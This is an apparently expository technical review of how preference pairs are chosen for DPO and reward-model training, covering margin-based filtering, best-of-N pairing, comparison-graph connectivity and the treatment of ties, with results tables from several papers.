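*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) does nearly the reverse of Selective DPO. It ranks pairs by signed implicit margin and keeps the lowest 10%. A Llama model that has already had preference training calculates the margins, and the selected pairs are then used to train a different model.

Qi and colleagues argue theoretically that pairs with small margins produce larger gradients because the weight σ(−d) is larger. The argument has two weaknesses. First, the weight keeps rising as d becomes more negative. They set pairs with negative d aside in the theory as undesirable, but their ranking selects those pairs first. Second, the margins are computed with the scoring model, whereas every pair starts with the same weight in the model about to be trained.

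The experiments cover four datasets. In one set of tests, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known winners. In the other, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Dataset | RewardBench: smallest margins | Random 10% | All data | AlpacaEval 2.0: smallest margins | Random 10% | All data |
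|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Training on the pairs with the smallest margins beat training on a random tenth of the data in all eight comparisons, by about 1 to 4 points. Compared with training on the full dataset, it gave lower RewardBench accuracy on three of the four datasets. Win rates were higher on two datasets and nearly level on the other two. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset in win rate, so part of the gain there may come from shorter training.

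With the Skywork data, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 83.5% with all the data to 61.4% with only the smallest-margin pairs, a large loss that the totals don't show. A random tenth of the data gave 63.4%, so most of the loss came from having less data, but choosing the hardest pairs did not prevent it.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the same idea to unlabeled pairs in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, to make good use of a limited annotation budget. They trained a Llama 3 8B model with a first round of DPO, sampled eight responses to each new prompt, and compared the model's implicit rewards for them. Training on the pairs with the smallest reward margins led to higher win rates than training on random pairs, and training on those with the largest margins led to lower ones. Because the pairs were selected before they were labeled, the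 selection couldn't depend on which response won and changed only the weights. In the concise-or-chatty example, this rule would keep all 100 pairs or none.

The model's own ranking matched the labels on 54–55% of the small-margin pairs and 61–63% of the large-margin pairs, so the labels on small-margin pairs contained more information that was new to the model.

### What could explain the conflict

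The methods differ in several ways at once.

| | Selective DPO | Smallest signed margins | Smallest margins before labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share kept | 50% or 60% | 10% | Several sizes |
| Scoring model | Copies of the model to be trained | A separate Llama model | The model to be trained |
| Source of labels | Existing dataset | Existing dataset | A reward model, after selection |
| Can the filter depend on the winner? | Yes | Yes | No |
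| Main measure | Chat win rates | RewardBench accuracy and chat win rates | Chat win rates |

The choice of measure can't fully explain the conflict, because Qi and colleagues also report gains in chat win rates. But the conflict is smaller than it first appears. On UltraFeedback, which both teams used, Selective DPO improved the length-controlled win rate by 7 to 12 points over the full dataset. Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins only matched the full dataset, though that is a surprisingly good result for the hardest pairs.

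The scoring model is also unlikely to explain much. Gao and colleagues found a similar order of difficulty across models, and when Qi and colleagues tried two other scoring models, RewardBench accuracy fell by only about one point. Xiao and colleagues found that of the roughly 15,000 prompts in one model's hardest quarter, more than 9,000 were also in another model's hardest quarter. If difficulty rankings agree this well, one team would have thrown away most of the pairs that the other kept.

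Label quality is a more likely explanation. In Yang's experiment, the same reward model labelled the pairs and was the main judge of the trained model, so by that standard no labels were wrong. In existing datasets, a strongly negative margin often indicates a labelling error, which would explain why such pairs did so badly in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, who developed BeeS.

Qi's results may show a similar problem among the pairs with the lowest margins. On the SHP dataset, keeping the lowest 5% of margins gave a RewardBench accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. The bottom few percent may be mostly mislabelled pairs, with difficult but correctly labelled pairs just above them. But 5% may also have been too little data, and the team did not report results for a random sample of that size, which would have helped rule this out.

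The results are also uncertain because scores from different papers aren't comparable. Before preference training, the Tulu model scored 2.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in Qi's experiments and 18.1% in those of Xiao and colleagues.

None of these studies tests both rules with the same scoring model, share of data and starting model. Qi and colleagues include a baseline called Selective DPO, but they describe it as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, which doesn't match Gao's method. It also keeps only 10% of the data, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance.

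The case for dropping badly misranked pairs seems fairly strong when labels are noisy. The evidence on pairs with margins near zero is much more mixed.

### Combining the two margins

Huang and colleagues argue that a useful pair is one where the external margin is large and the model hasn't caught up with it. Their measure, alignment potential, is

$$M_{AP} = |r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)| - |\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)|$$

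where r is an outside reward model's score and r̂ is the implicit reward. The natural version would omit the absolute values, so that a pair the model ranks the wrong way round gets a very high score. Huang and colleagues rejected it because of cases like one in which the reward model preferred a wrong answer by 6.2 points. The language model preferred the right answer, with an implicit margin of −5.5. The signed version gives 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset average. With absolute values, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

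This protects against wrong labels, but the pair would have received the same low score if the reward model had been right and the language model confidently wrong.

The subtraction also mixes units, since a reward model's points are not log-odds, and β determines how much weight the implicit margin gets relative to the external margin. The rice pair has an external margin of 3, so its alignment potential is 2.6 with β = 0.1 and 1.0 with β = 0.5. As β approaches zero, the ranking becomes a ranking by external margin, and as β grows very large, it becomes a ranking by implicit margin, smallest first.

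Huang and colleagues' Llama and Gemma models did better when trained on the top 40% of pairs by alignment potential than on the same share chosen by either margin alone or at random. Zhang and colleagues tested alignment potential independently, measuring win rates against each starting model on AlpacaEval prompts. Selecting pairs this way instead of using all the data raised the win rate from 78.4% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.9% to 71.1% for Qwen3 8B.

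### Keeping the middle

Zhang and colleagues ran influence experiments that suggest both extremes can be harmful. They trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, calculated each pair's influence using 3,000 validation pairs, and divided the training pairs into thirds. They then trained the models further on each third separately and tested them on 300 other pairs.

Training on the lowest-influence third raised test loss and pushed the average implicit margin below zero. With the highest third, test loss fell and then rose while the average margin kept growing, which suggests that the model was greatly increasing a few margins at the expense of the rest. Only the middle third steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the validation labels are too subjective to be a perfect guide, so a pair that fits them extremely well isn't necessarily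 a good one.

Across pairs, implicit margin and influence were positively correlated, with a correlation of up to 0.67 in one of the models. Pairs with larger margins have smaller weights, but their gradients tend to point in a direction that helps on other pairs. The argument that small margins give large gradients leaves out this effect of direction, since a hard pair can have a large gradient that points the wrong way.

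Calculating exact influence for 5,000 pairs on a 1-billion-parameter model took about ten hours. For larger models, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that took five minutes in the same test. One is the implicit margin after a short round of training. The other is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. They keep a pair only if both scores fall in a middle range.

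This rule kept 52–64% of the data. On AlpacaEval prompts, it raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4% to 87.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 63.9% to 71.5% for Qwen3 8B. A Llama model trained only on the dropped pairs still beat its starting model 61% of the time, so those pairs were less useful but still had some value. Because they included both the easiest and the hardest pairs, this result doesn't show how much the hard ones contributed.

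### Imitating the chosen response

Pang and colleagues propose keeping the difficult pairs but training on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, defines difficulty by the gap between the ratings already in the dataset, so it filters by external margin. The model first trains with DPO on pairs with a gap of at least τ, from the widest gap to the narrowest. It then trains on the remaining pairs with the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. The method switches losses because DPO on two similar responses can lower the probability of both, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

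With τ = 0.5, UltraFeedback has 7,387 difficult pairs, about 12% of the dataset. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest margin in the ratings, which suggests that most of these pairs are ties.

Compared with standard DPO, MixDPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.4% to 14.4% and its raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7%. But it lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard from 20.4% to 16.6%. In an ablation, training stopped after the same DPO stage, so the difficult pairs were discarded. This gave a lower length-controlled win rate than training the model to imitate them.

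The benefit depends heavily on which pairs the model imitates. At τ = 1, with 18,653 pairs in the imitation stage, the length-controlled rate was 6.5%. At τ = 1.5, with about half the dataset, it was 3.8%, almost the same as before any preference training. Pang and colleagues also swapped the roles of the most difficult tenth and the next tenth, and the rate dropped to 8.7%, below standard DPO. This drop suggests that the method is sensitive to noisy ratings, though they present the swap as a test of robustness to them.

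Imitation also trains the model only on the chosen response, so the model can learn the content of a difficult answer without learning why someone preferred it to the rejected one.

Pang and colleagues support keeping difficult pairs by citing Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who, they say, found that filtering these pairs out hurts DPO on tests of trustworthiness. That paper, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, mainly compares DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Its tests on real preference data use SafeRLHF, in which labels show which response in each pair is more helpful, which is safer, and whether each one is safe. In training, the preferred response is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise.

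These labels contain no ratings, so they can't provide the rating gap that MixDPO uses. Pairs with two safe responses might count as difficult because the safety labels don't separate them, but dropping those pairs would remove every comparison based on helpfulness, including those the model found easy. The study is therefore weak evidence about difficulty filters.

Xu and colleagues give a better reason for caution in another part of the same paper. They consider three possible responses and a dataset that compares only the first two. DPO reaches its minimum loss as long as the model never produces the loser, even if the model gives the winner a probability of 10% and the third response, which is not in the dataset, a probability of 90%. If a difficulty filter removes every comparison involving a certain kind of response, the DPO loss no longer limits how often the model produces that kind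 of response.

### Distinctions the model does not yet make

Selective DPO scores each pair by its loss under models trained on other pairs. A low loss means that a model can learn the distinction from those other pairs. The filter keeps the pairs with the lowest loss, so it removes pairs that would have taught the model something new along with those that have wrong labels.

In Gao and colleagues' examples of the easiest pairs, the chosen response is short and correct, and the rejected one is full of giggling and stage directions. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to fall, the labels are still right but the tasks are harder, such as adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit one or translating from Japanese into Filipino. A filter that removes these harder pairs may improve a chatbot's manner without teaching it this kind of arithmetic.

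Their results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, fit this pattern.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all pairs | Selective DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Selective DPO scored below standard DPO for all four models, though only slightly for Gemma. Mistral's score fell partly because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought its score back to 28.6%. In Pang's experiments, MixDPO left Mistral's score at 38.5%, the same as before preference training, while Selective DPO lowered it to 28.5%.

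The same mechanism can remove a minority's preferences. If the 20 annotators who preferred the chatty answer belonged to a group with different tastes, a model trained mostly on the majority's preferences would assign their pairs a high loss. Held-out loss alone can't distinguish such a group from 20 careless annotators.

Difficulty also changes as models improve, so a filtered dataset doesn't transfer well to a stronger model. Filtering for Gao's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would remove about 36% of the pairs. If the order of difficulty is the same for the 14-billion-parameter model, that model could still have used nearly half of the removed pairs.

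## Pairing the best sample with the worst

The usual way to build preference pairs from a model's own outputs is itself a filtering rule. A pipeline samples N responses to a prompt, ranks them with a reward model or judge, and uses the top one as the chosen response. Best-against-worst pairing uses the bottom one as the rejected response, while best-against-random pairing picks the rejected response at random from the other N − 1. N responses can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so either rule keeps one of 6 possible pairs when N = 4 and one of 2,016 when N = 64.

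In *West-of-N* (2024), Pace, Mallinson and colleagues used best-against-worst pairing to train reward models. They trained a preference model on half of their human labels, then used it to find the best and worst of 64 responses to each remaining prompt. Adding these pairs to the human data raised a reward model's accuracy by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the human data had gained about 1% in earlier work. Developers usually draw fewer samples per prompt for DPO. The LLM-jp-4 recipe draws four, and Xiao and colleagues note in their study of prompt difficulty that five are enough for large gains.

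*West-of-N* justifies the rule by arguing that its labels are more likely to be right. If the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label on a best-against-worst pair is correct with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε as N grows. This assumption must hold even for the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which are the most likely to be ranked there because of a scoring error. Pace and colleagues also found it useful to drop the pairs labeled with the least confidence and those with improbable responses.

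The rule rarely pairs two responses unless their scores rank far apart. A response's quantile F is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than it does. Two samples with quantiles F > F′ become a best-against-worst pair only if the other N − 2 samples all fall between them, which has probability (F − F′)^(N−2). With N = 8, this probability is 53% for samples at the 95th and 5th percentiles but only 0.4% for samples at the 70th and 30th. If the best sample is instead paired with a random one of the others, the probabilities are 10.5% and 1.7%.

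### The reward that fits the pairs

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such pairs. They assume that each response has a true reward, which nobody observes, and that the judge always identifies the best of N. They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the base distribution, the distribution that produced the N samples. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so one reward can fit every pair:

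$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{P_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

P_BoN is the probability that y is the best of N samples. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-N sampling, writes it as the base probability times F^(N−1), times a correction for drawing the same response more than once. For long texts, where any single response is very improbable, the correction is close to N for every response and cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The learned gap between two responses is then

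$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = (N-1)\,\ln\frac{F}{F'}$$

If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N samples, ln F becomes ln[F/(1 − F)], because the probability of being the worst is proportional to (1 − F)^(N−1). With N = 8, the two versions give these gaps in log-odds:

| Percentiles of the two responses | Rejected response drawn at random | Rejected response is the worst of another 8 |
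|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 11.3 | 15.4 |
| 90th and 50th | 4.1 | 15.4 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.67 | 16.8 |

Both versions rank responses in the same order as the true reward, but neither preserves the size of the differences between them. The formula uses only ranks, so the gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles is the same whether the better response is a great improvement or a trivial one. With a random rejected response, the learned reward separates bad responses widely from mediocre ones but barely separates good ones from excellent ones. The gap between the 99th and 90th percentiles is 0.67, which gives the 99th-percentile response only a 66% chance of winning. Using the worst response as the rejected one produces large gaps at both ends of the scale.

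Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found the same kind of distortion in best-of-n sampling itself in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Best-of-n sampling is essentially equivalent to ordinary reward-based training with the rewards kept in the same order but spaced differently.

The formula also shows what DPO would do with these pairs if the base distribution is the reference model and the trained model can represent any distribution. With β = 1 and a random rejected response, the ideal model reproduces best-of-N sampling exactly. Lowering β to 0.1 makes the log-probability changes ten times as large, so training on pairs built from 8 samples is equivalent to best-of-71 sampling. If the rejected response is the worst one, the model multiplies each probability by a power of F/(1 − F), which grows without limit as F approaches 1. The ideal model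 would then put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, including any that the judge overrated.

### Pairs from the same set of samples

In practice, both responses come from the same N samples, so the chosen one always scores higher. In the simplified version, the rejected response is a fresh draw, which beats the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), or 11% of the time when N = 8. These reversals keep the target odds of preferring the higher-scoring response finite. Without them, the target odds are infinite for every pair, so best-against-random and best-against-worst data differ only in how often each pair appears.

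Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical versions approach the simplified ones as N grows, if the possible rewards form a convex set and stay within a fixed bound. For best-against-random pairs, the average squared difference between the learned gaps is at most c/(N − 1) for some constant c. The difference shrinks because a random pick from a large set of remaining samples is almost a fresh draw.

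For best-against-worst pairs, the limit is cρ^N, with ρ below 1. This shrinks exponentially as N grows, but ρ depends on the probability of drawing the single best or single worst possible response. If that probability is one in a million, ρ^64 is 0.99994, so the result guarantees almost nothing for realistic numbers of samples. The fixed bound on rewards may also rule out the log ratio itself when N is large, because the gaps in the simplified version grow in proportion to N.

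### Connectivity and the comparison graph

With limited data, a model also has to estimate its rewards from the comparisons it happens to get. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of comparisons supports this with connectivity:

$$\lambda(P,Q) = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

f and g are any two rewards the model can represent, and Δf and Δg are the gaps they assign to a pair. P is the distribution of training comparisons and Q that of test comparisons. The ratio compares how much Δf and Δg differ on training pairs with how much they differ on test pairs, and connectivity is its lowest possible value. If connectivity is close to zero, two rewards can assign similar gaps to nearly all the training pairs but very different gaps to the test pairs.

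Suppose the test compares each pair of the three drafts A, B and C equally often. If training does too, connectivity is 1. If 90% of the training comparisons are between A and C, and 5% are for each of the other two pairs, connectivity falls to 0.15. The hardest error to detect is then a wrong reward for B, which affects only a tenth of the training comparisons but two thirds of the test comparisons. If training compares only A and C, connectivity is zero.

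In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and the thickness of each line shows the share of comparisons between the two responses it joins. As N grows, the best of N is almost always the same response. If the rejected response is chosen at random, the graph becomes a star with the best response at the centre, but it shrinks to a single line between the best and the worst if the rejected response is always the worst.

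Pairing the best response with each of the others forms a star, which links all the responses through the best one. But the best response beats the 60th-percentile response almost as reliably as it beats the 40th, so these wins give little evidence about which of the two is better. When both responses in a pair come from the same set of samples, the best one always wins, so the model can only learn the order of the others by generalising.

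Middling responses drop out well before N becomes very large. The share of pairs in which both responses come from the middle half of the distribution falls as follows:

| N | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 18% | 6% |
| 8 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 0.002% |

The connectivity theorems are weaker than this picture suggests. For pairs with a random rejected response, the upper bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as N grows, and for best-against-worst pairs the upper bound never falls below a constant. Measured connectivity did fall as N grew, on both synthetic data and UltraFeedback, and this is better evidence than the theorems.

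Connectivity also helps explain differences between existing datasets. In their earlier paper on pairwise comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
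| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat the two datasets with low connectivity. UltraFeedback beat SHP despite its lower connectivity, perhaps because its margins were larger, though it also had the advantage of matching the test. The four datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them can't separate these causes. In a synthetic test in the same paper, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high.

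Uneven comparisons can also mislead DPO when the model is inflexible, as in the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues. Pairing the best response with the worst would not cause that reversal, because those comparisons push the model in the right direction.

### How many samples to draw

A larger N widens the gaps in the target reward, so the model can make larger errors without getting the order wrong. A larger N also lowers connectivity, which makes the errors larger. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy, with an error term proportional to 1/(N²λ). They conclude that developers should use a large N when they have few pairs and a small N when they have many.

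Experiments support this advice more than the bound does. The number of training pairs, n, multiplies the whole error term, so the same N minimizes the term for any n.

The synthetic experiment used 16 items, a small neural network and the simplified version with a random rejected response. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From n = 8,192 upwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger value, and at n = 131,072 it was ahead of N = 8 by up to 10 percent. Lower connectivity would cause such a crossover.

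On real text, a small N never overtook a large one. The team sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked them with a Skywork reward model, and trained a linear layer on top of the frozen Llama model to predict the rankings. A larger N helped when pairs were scarce, but the advantage faded as n grew. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs at small n and did about as well at large n. Three other base models gave broadly the same results.

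Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity mattered less here because the test did not compare all kinds of response equally. Developers often build pairs from UltraFeedback by matching the top-rated response with a random other one, as Pace and colleagues did. A test set built that way would contain few of the comparisons between middling responses that best-of-N training leaves out.

The choice of N also depends on whether the goal is to train on fewer pairs or to generate fewer responses. On UltraFeedback, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The first set requires 32,768 generated responses and the second 16,384, so a small N is better when generation is the main constraint.

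The advice to use a large N when human labels are scarce is less well supported. The paper says a knockout tournament can find the best of N responses with about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds, and the tournament takes N − 1 comparisons. Choosing the best of 16 responses for each of 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, almost four times as many as labelling 8,192 ordinary pairs. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they may be able to do with images.

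### Changing the base distribution

Developers can also change which responses they sample, for instance by using another model or filtering the samples before pairing them. Pukdee and colleagues define the between-mass of two responses as F − F′, the probability that a sample scores between them. They advise developers to increase it for the comparisons that matter most in use. For safety, this would mean sampling more responses that are flawed but not dangerous, to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. For reasoning, it would mean sampling more solutions that are nearly correct, and for general use, responses that range widely from middling to good.

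The test used 512 best-against-random pairs per dataset, with N = 4. Upsampling a band that covered 30% of the score distribution meant keeping every response in the band and a fifth of those outside it, which raised the band's share of the samples to 68%. Downsampling did the reverse, which lowered the share to 8%.

| Test data | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
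| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring or fewer low-scoring responses |
| GSM8K (reasoning) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
| UltraFeedback (general) | Fewer mid-to-high-scoring responses | More mid-to-high-scoring responses |

Pukdee and colleagues consider these results consistent with the between-mass principle. The results show that the base distribution matters, but they don't match what the formula for the learned gap predicts. The gap depends on F/F′, which equals 1 + (F − F′)/F′, so adding samples between two responses widens it, and adding samples below the worse one narrows it. Upsampling the lowest 30% of responses multiplies every quantile in that band by the same factor, about 2.3, which leaves gaps within the band unchanged and shrinks all others. By the formula, this should have made the ranking harder to learn,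 but it was the change that helped most on the safety data. Upsampling the highest 30% leaves some gaps unchanged and widens the rest, which should have made the ranking easier to learn, but it lowered accuracy on all three datasets.

A simpler explanation is that training works better when it includes the kinds of comparison that appear in the test. Upsampling the lowest band raises the share of pairs with both responses in that band from under 1% to about 22%. Upsampling the highest band raises the share of pairs with two high-scoring responses from 15% to 58%, which leaves fewer comparisons that involve a poor response. If so, the effect would come more from connectivity than from margins. The formula is also only approximate here, since with N = 4 the practical version may still be far from the simplified one.

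The choice of test pairs also limits the reasoning result. Each GSM8K pair contains a correct answer and the incorrect answer that the reward model scored highest, but the team kept only pairs in which the correct answer scored at least 2 points higher. This removes every case where the reward model preferred the wrong answer, so the test measures agreement with the reward model better than it measures mathematical judgement.

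### When the worst sample is too bad

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that drawing more samples often does not help when the highest-scoring response is paired with the lowest-scoring one. This suggests that the most extreme scores do not always make the best pairs. They trained four Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on these pairs, drawing between 5 and 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 43.1% with 200.

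They then fixed the number of samples at 200 and varied which ones they paired. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores and picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These form 21 possible pairs, and they trained each of the four models on each kind of pair.

Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ gave the best results in most cases. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reached 48.18%, about 5 points more than pairing the highest sample with the lowest from the same 200, and 3 points more than pairing the best with the worst of 5 samples. Pairs with a small gap did much worse. For example, pairing μ + 2σ with μ + σ reached 34.63%.

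A smaller set of runs with 400 samples shows which end of the pair causes the trouble. In each of these runs, the chosen response was the highest-scoring one:

| Rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% |
| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Anything from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well, so the exact position seems to matter less than avoiding the lowest score. If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 200 would average only about 0.75σ below μ − 2σ, which is a small gap to explain a 5-point loss. The lowest-scoring responses may therefore be different in kind, such as broken or off-topic text. A model can learn to avoid such responses without learning what separates an ordinary answer from a good one. The team did not examine the texts to check this.

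Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting, and training loss was indeed lowest on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. They argue theoretically that the score gap grows with the number of samples until the loss is almost flat and the model learns nothing more from the pair. But the loss they analyse uses the reward model's scores, which standard DPO does not use. Their argument holds only if a wide gap in those scores also makes DPO's implicit margin grow quickly.

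They recommend choosing the best of all n samples and rejecting the worst of just five. The worst of five is typically near the 13th percentile, while the worst of 200 is near the 0.3rd, so rejecting the worst of five keeps the rejected responses varied and fairly ordinary as n grows. With this method, performance rose steadily from 5 to 200 samples on all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct after 100. But the gains are modest for so much extra sampling. With 400 samples, DPO reached 49.1%, compared with 45.2% in their own run with 5 samples and 48.2% in an earlier paper's run with 5.

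In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) scored four images per prompt and trained an image-generation model with DPO on all six pairs, only the pair with the widest score gap, or only the pair with the narrowest. Training on the widest-gap pair gave the best results, followed by all six pairs and then the narrowest-gap pair. It is also possible to use all the samples without forming pairs.

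Their alternative weights each image by its standardised score, which is how many standard deviations it scores above or below the group's average. In their example, four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Training on all six pairs amounts to weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which makes the second image more likely and the third less likely although they are almost equally bad. The standardised weights are 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64, so training favours the one good image and discourages the other three about equally. This method uses every image and did better than training on the widest pair alone. But like any method that trains on the size of score differences, it learns from errors in those differences.

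## Discarding ties

A tie is a pair of responses that people or a judge consider equally good. Minimum-gap rules drop ties, best-against-worst pairing rarely forms them, and many annotation guidelines forbid them, as Chen and colleagues noted in their 2024 paper on extending DPO to ties.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Ten reward models gave the two responses an average gap of 0.0027, but the dataset still lists one as preferred. Discarding the pair removes an arbitrary label, but it also removes the evidence that the difference between these two questions doesn't matter.

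### How ties hold a model in place

If a flexible model reaches the optimum of the DPO loss, its probabilities for two responses y and y′ satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p is the probability that people prefer y. On a true tie p is one half, the last factor is 1, and the ideal model keeps the reference model's ratio.

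For the rice pair, the reference model's log-probability for A is 21 lower than for B. If readers liked both answers equally, the ideal model would keep that difference at 21. Once the tie is discarded, training on other pairs can change the difference. If longer answers usually win elsewhere in the data, training will probably raise A's probability relative to B's, and no remaining pair will counteract the change.

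Training on a tie constrains only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both responses can become more likely or less likely together, so a tie between two bad answers doesn't teach the model to avoid either of them.

### Two models of ties

Discarding ties can also distort the rewards the model learns from the remaining pairs, depending on how the ties arise. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, but statisticians have extended it in two ways that do, and Chen and colleagues built both extensions into DPO.

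Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive small differences. If d is the true reward gap between y and y′, the judge perceives d plus some noise and declares a tie when the result is smaller than a threshold α. With ν = e^α, the probabilities are

$$P(y \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \quad P(y' \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d-\alpha), \quad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

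Davidson's model, from 1970, starts from the requirement that the odds of a win against a loss equal e^d, however many ties there are. It then makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities, which gives

$$P(y \text{ wins}) : P(\text{tie}) : P(y' \text{ wins}) = e^{d/2} : 2\nu : e^{-d/2}$$

In both models, a larger ν makes ties more likely. Two equally good responses tie half the time when ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model or ν = 1 in the Davidson model.

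Under Davidson's model, dropping ties leaves the odds between two responses at e^d, where d is the true gap between their scores, so a Bradley–Terry fit still recovers d. The filter changes only how much weight each pair gets in the fit, mostly by removing comparisons between closely matched responses. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties makes the fitted gaps larger than the true ones, by the same algebra as a threshold on a noisy score.

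Forcing annotators to choose has the opposite effect and shrinks the learned gaps. Liu and colleagues prove this under the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that annotators who see no difference pick a winner at random. The table shows both treatments under both models, with the values of ν above.

| True gap | Rao–Kupper: share of ties | Gap after dropping ties | Gap after coin flips | Davidson: share of ties | Gap after dropping ties | Gap after coin flips |
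|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 49% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 25% | 2.80 | 1.61 | 39% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5% | 5.05 | 3.51 | 21% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

Liu and colleagues propose correcting the loss for the shrinkage, but the correction requires an estimate of ν and would be wrong for data in which annotators behave as Davidson assumed.

A team with repeated judgements of the same pairs could check whether Davidson's model or the Rao–Kupper model fits better by dropping the ties and comparing the gaps between three responses. The two smaller gaps add up to the largest under Davidson's model, but to more than the largest under the Rao–Kupper model, as they also do after a threshold on noisy scores.

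### Where ties come from in practice

Some ties result more from how the judge scores than from the responses themselves. *IdeaReward* (2026), a study of models that rate research ideas, found that language-model judges restricted to whole numbers often gave exactly equal scores in more than 40–60% of comparisons, while the study's own reward models did so in at most 1.14%. Rounding hides small differences, much as a threshold of perception does, so dropping these ties should widen the remaining gaps if the same noisy scores also determine the winners.

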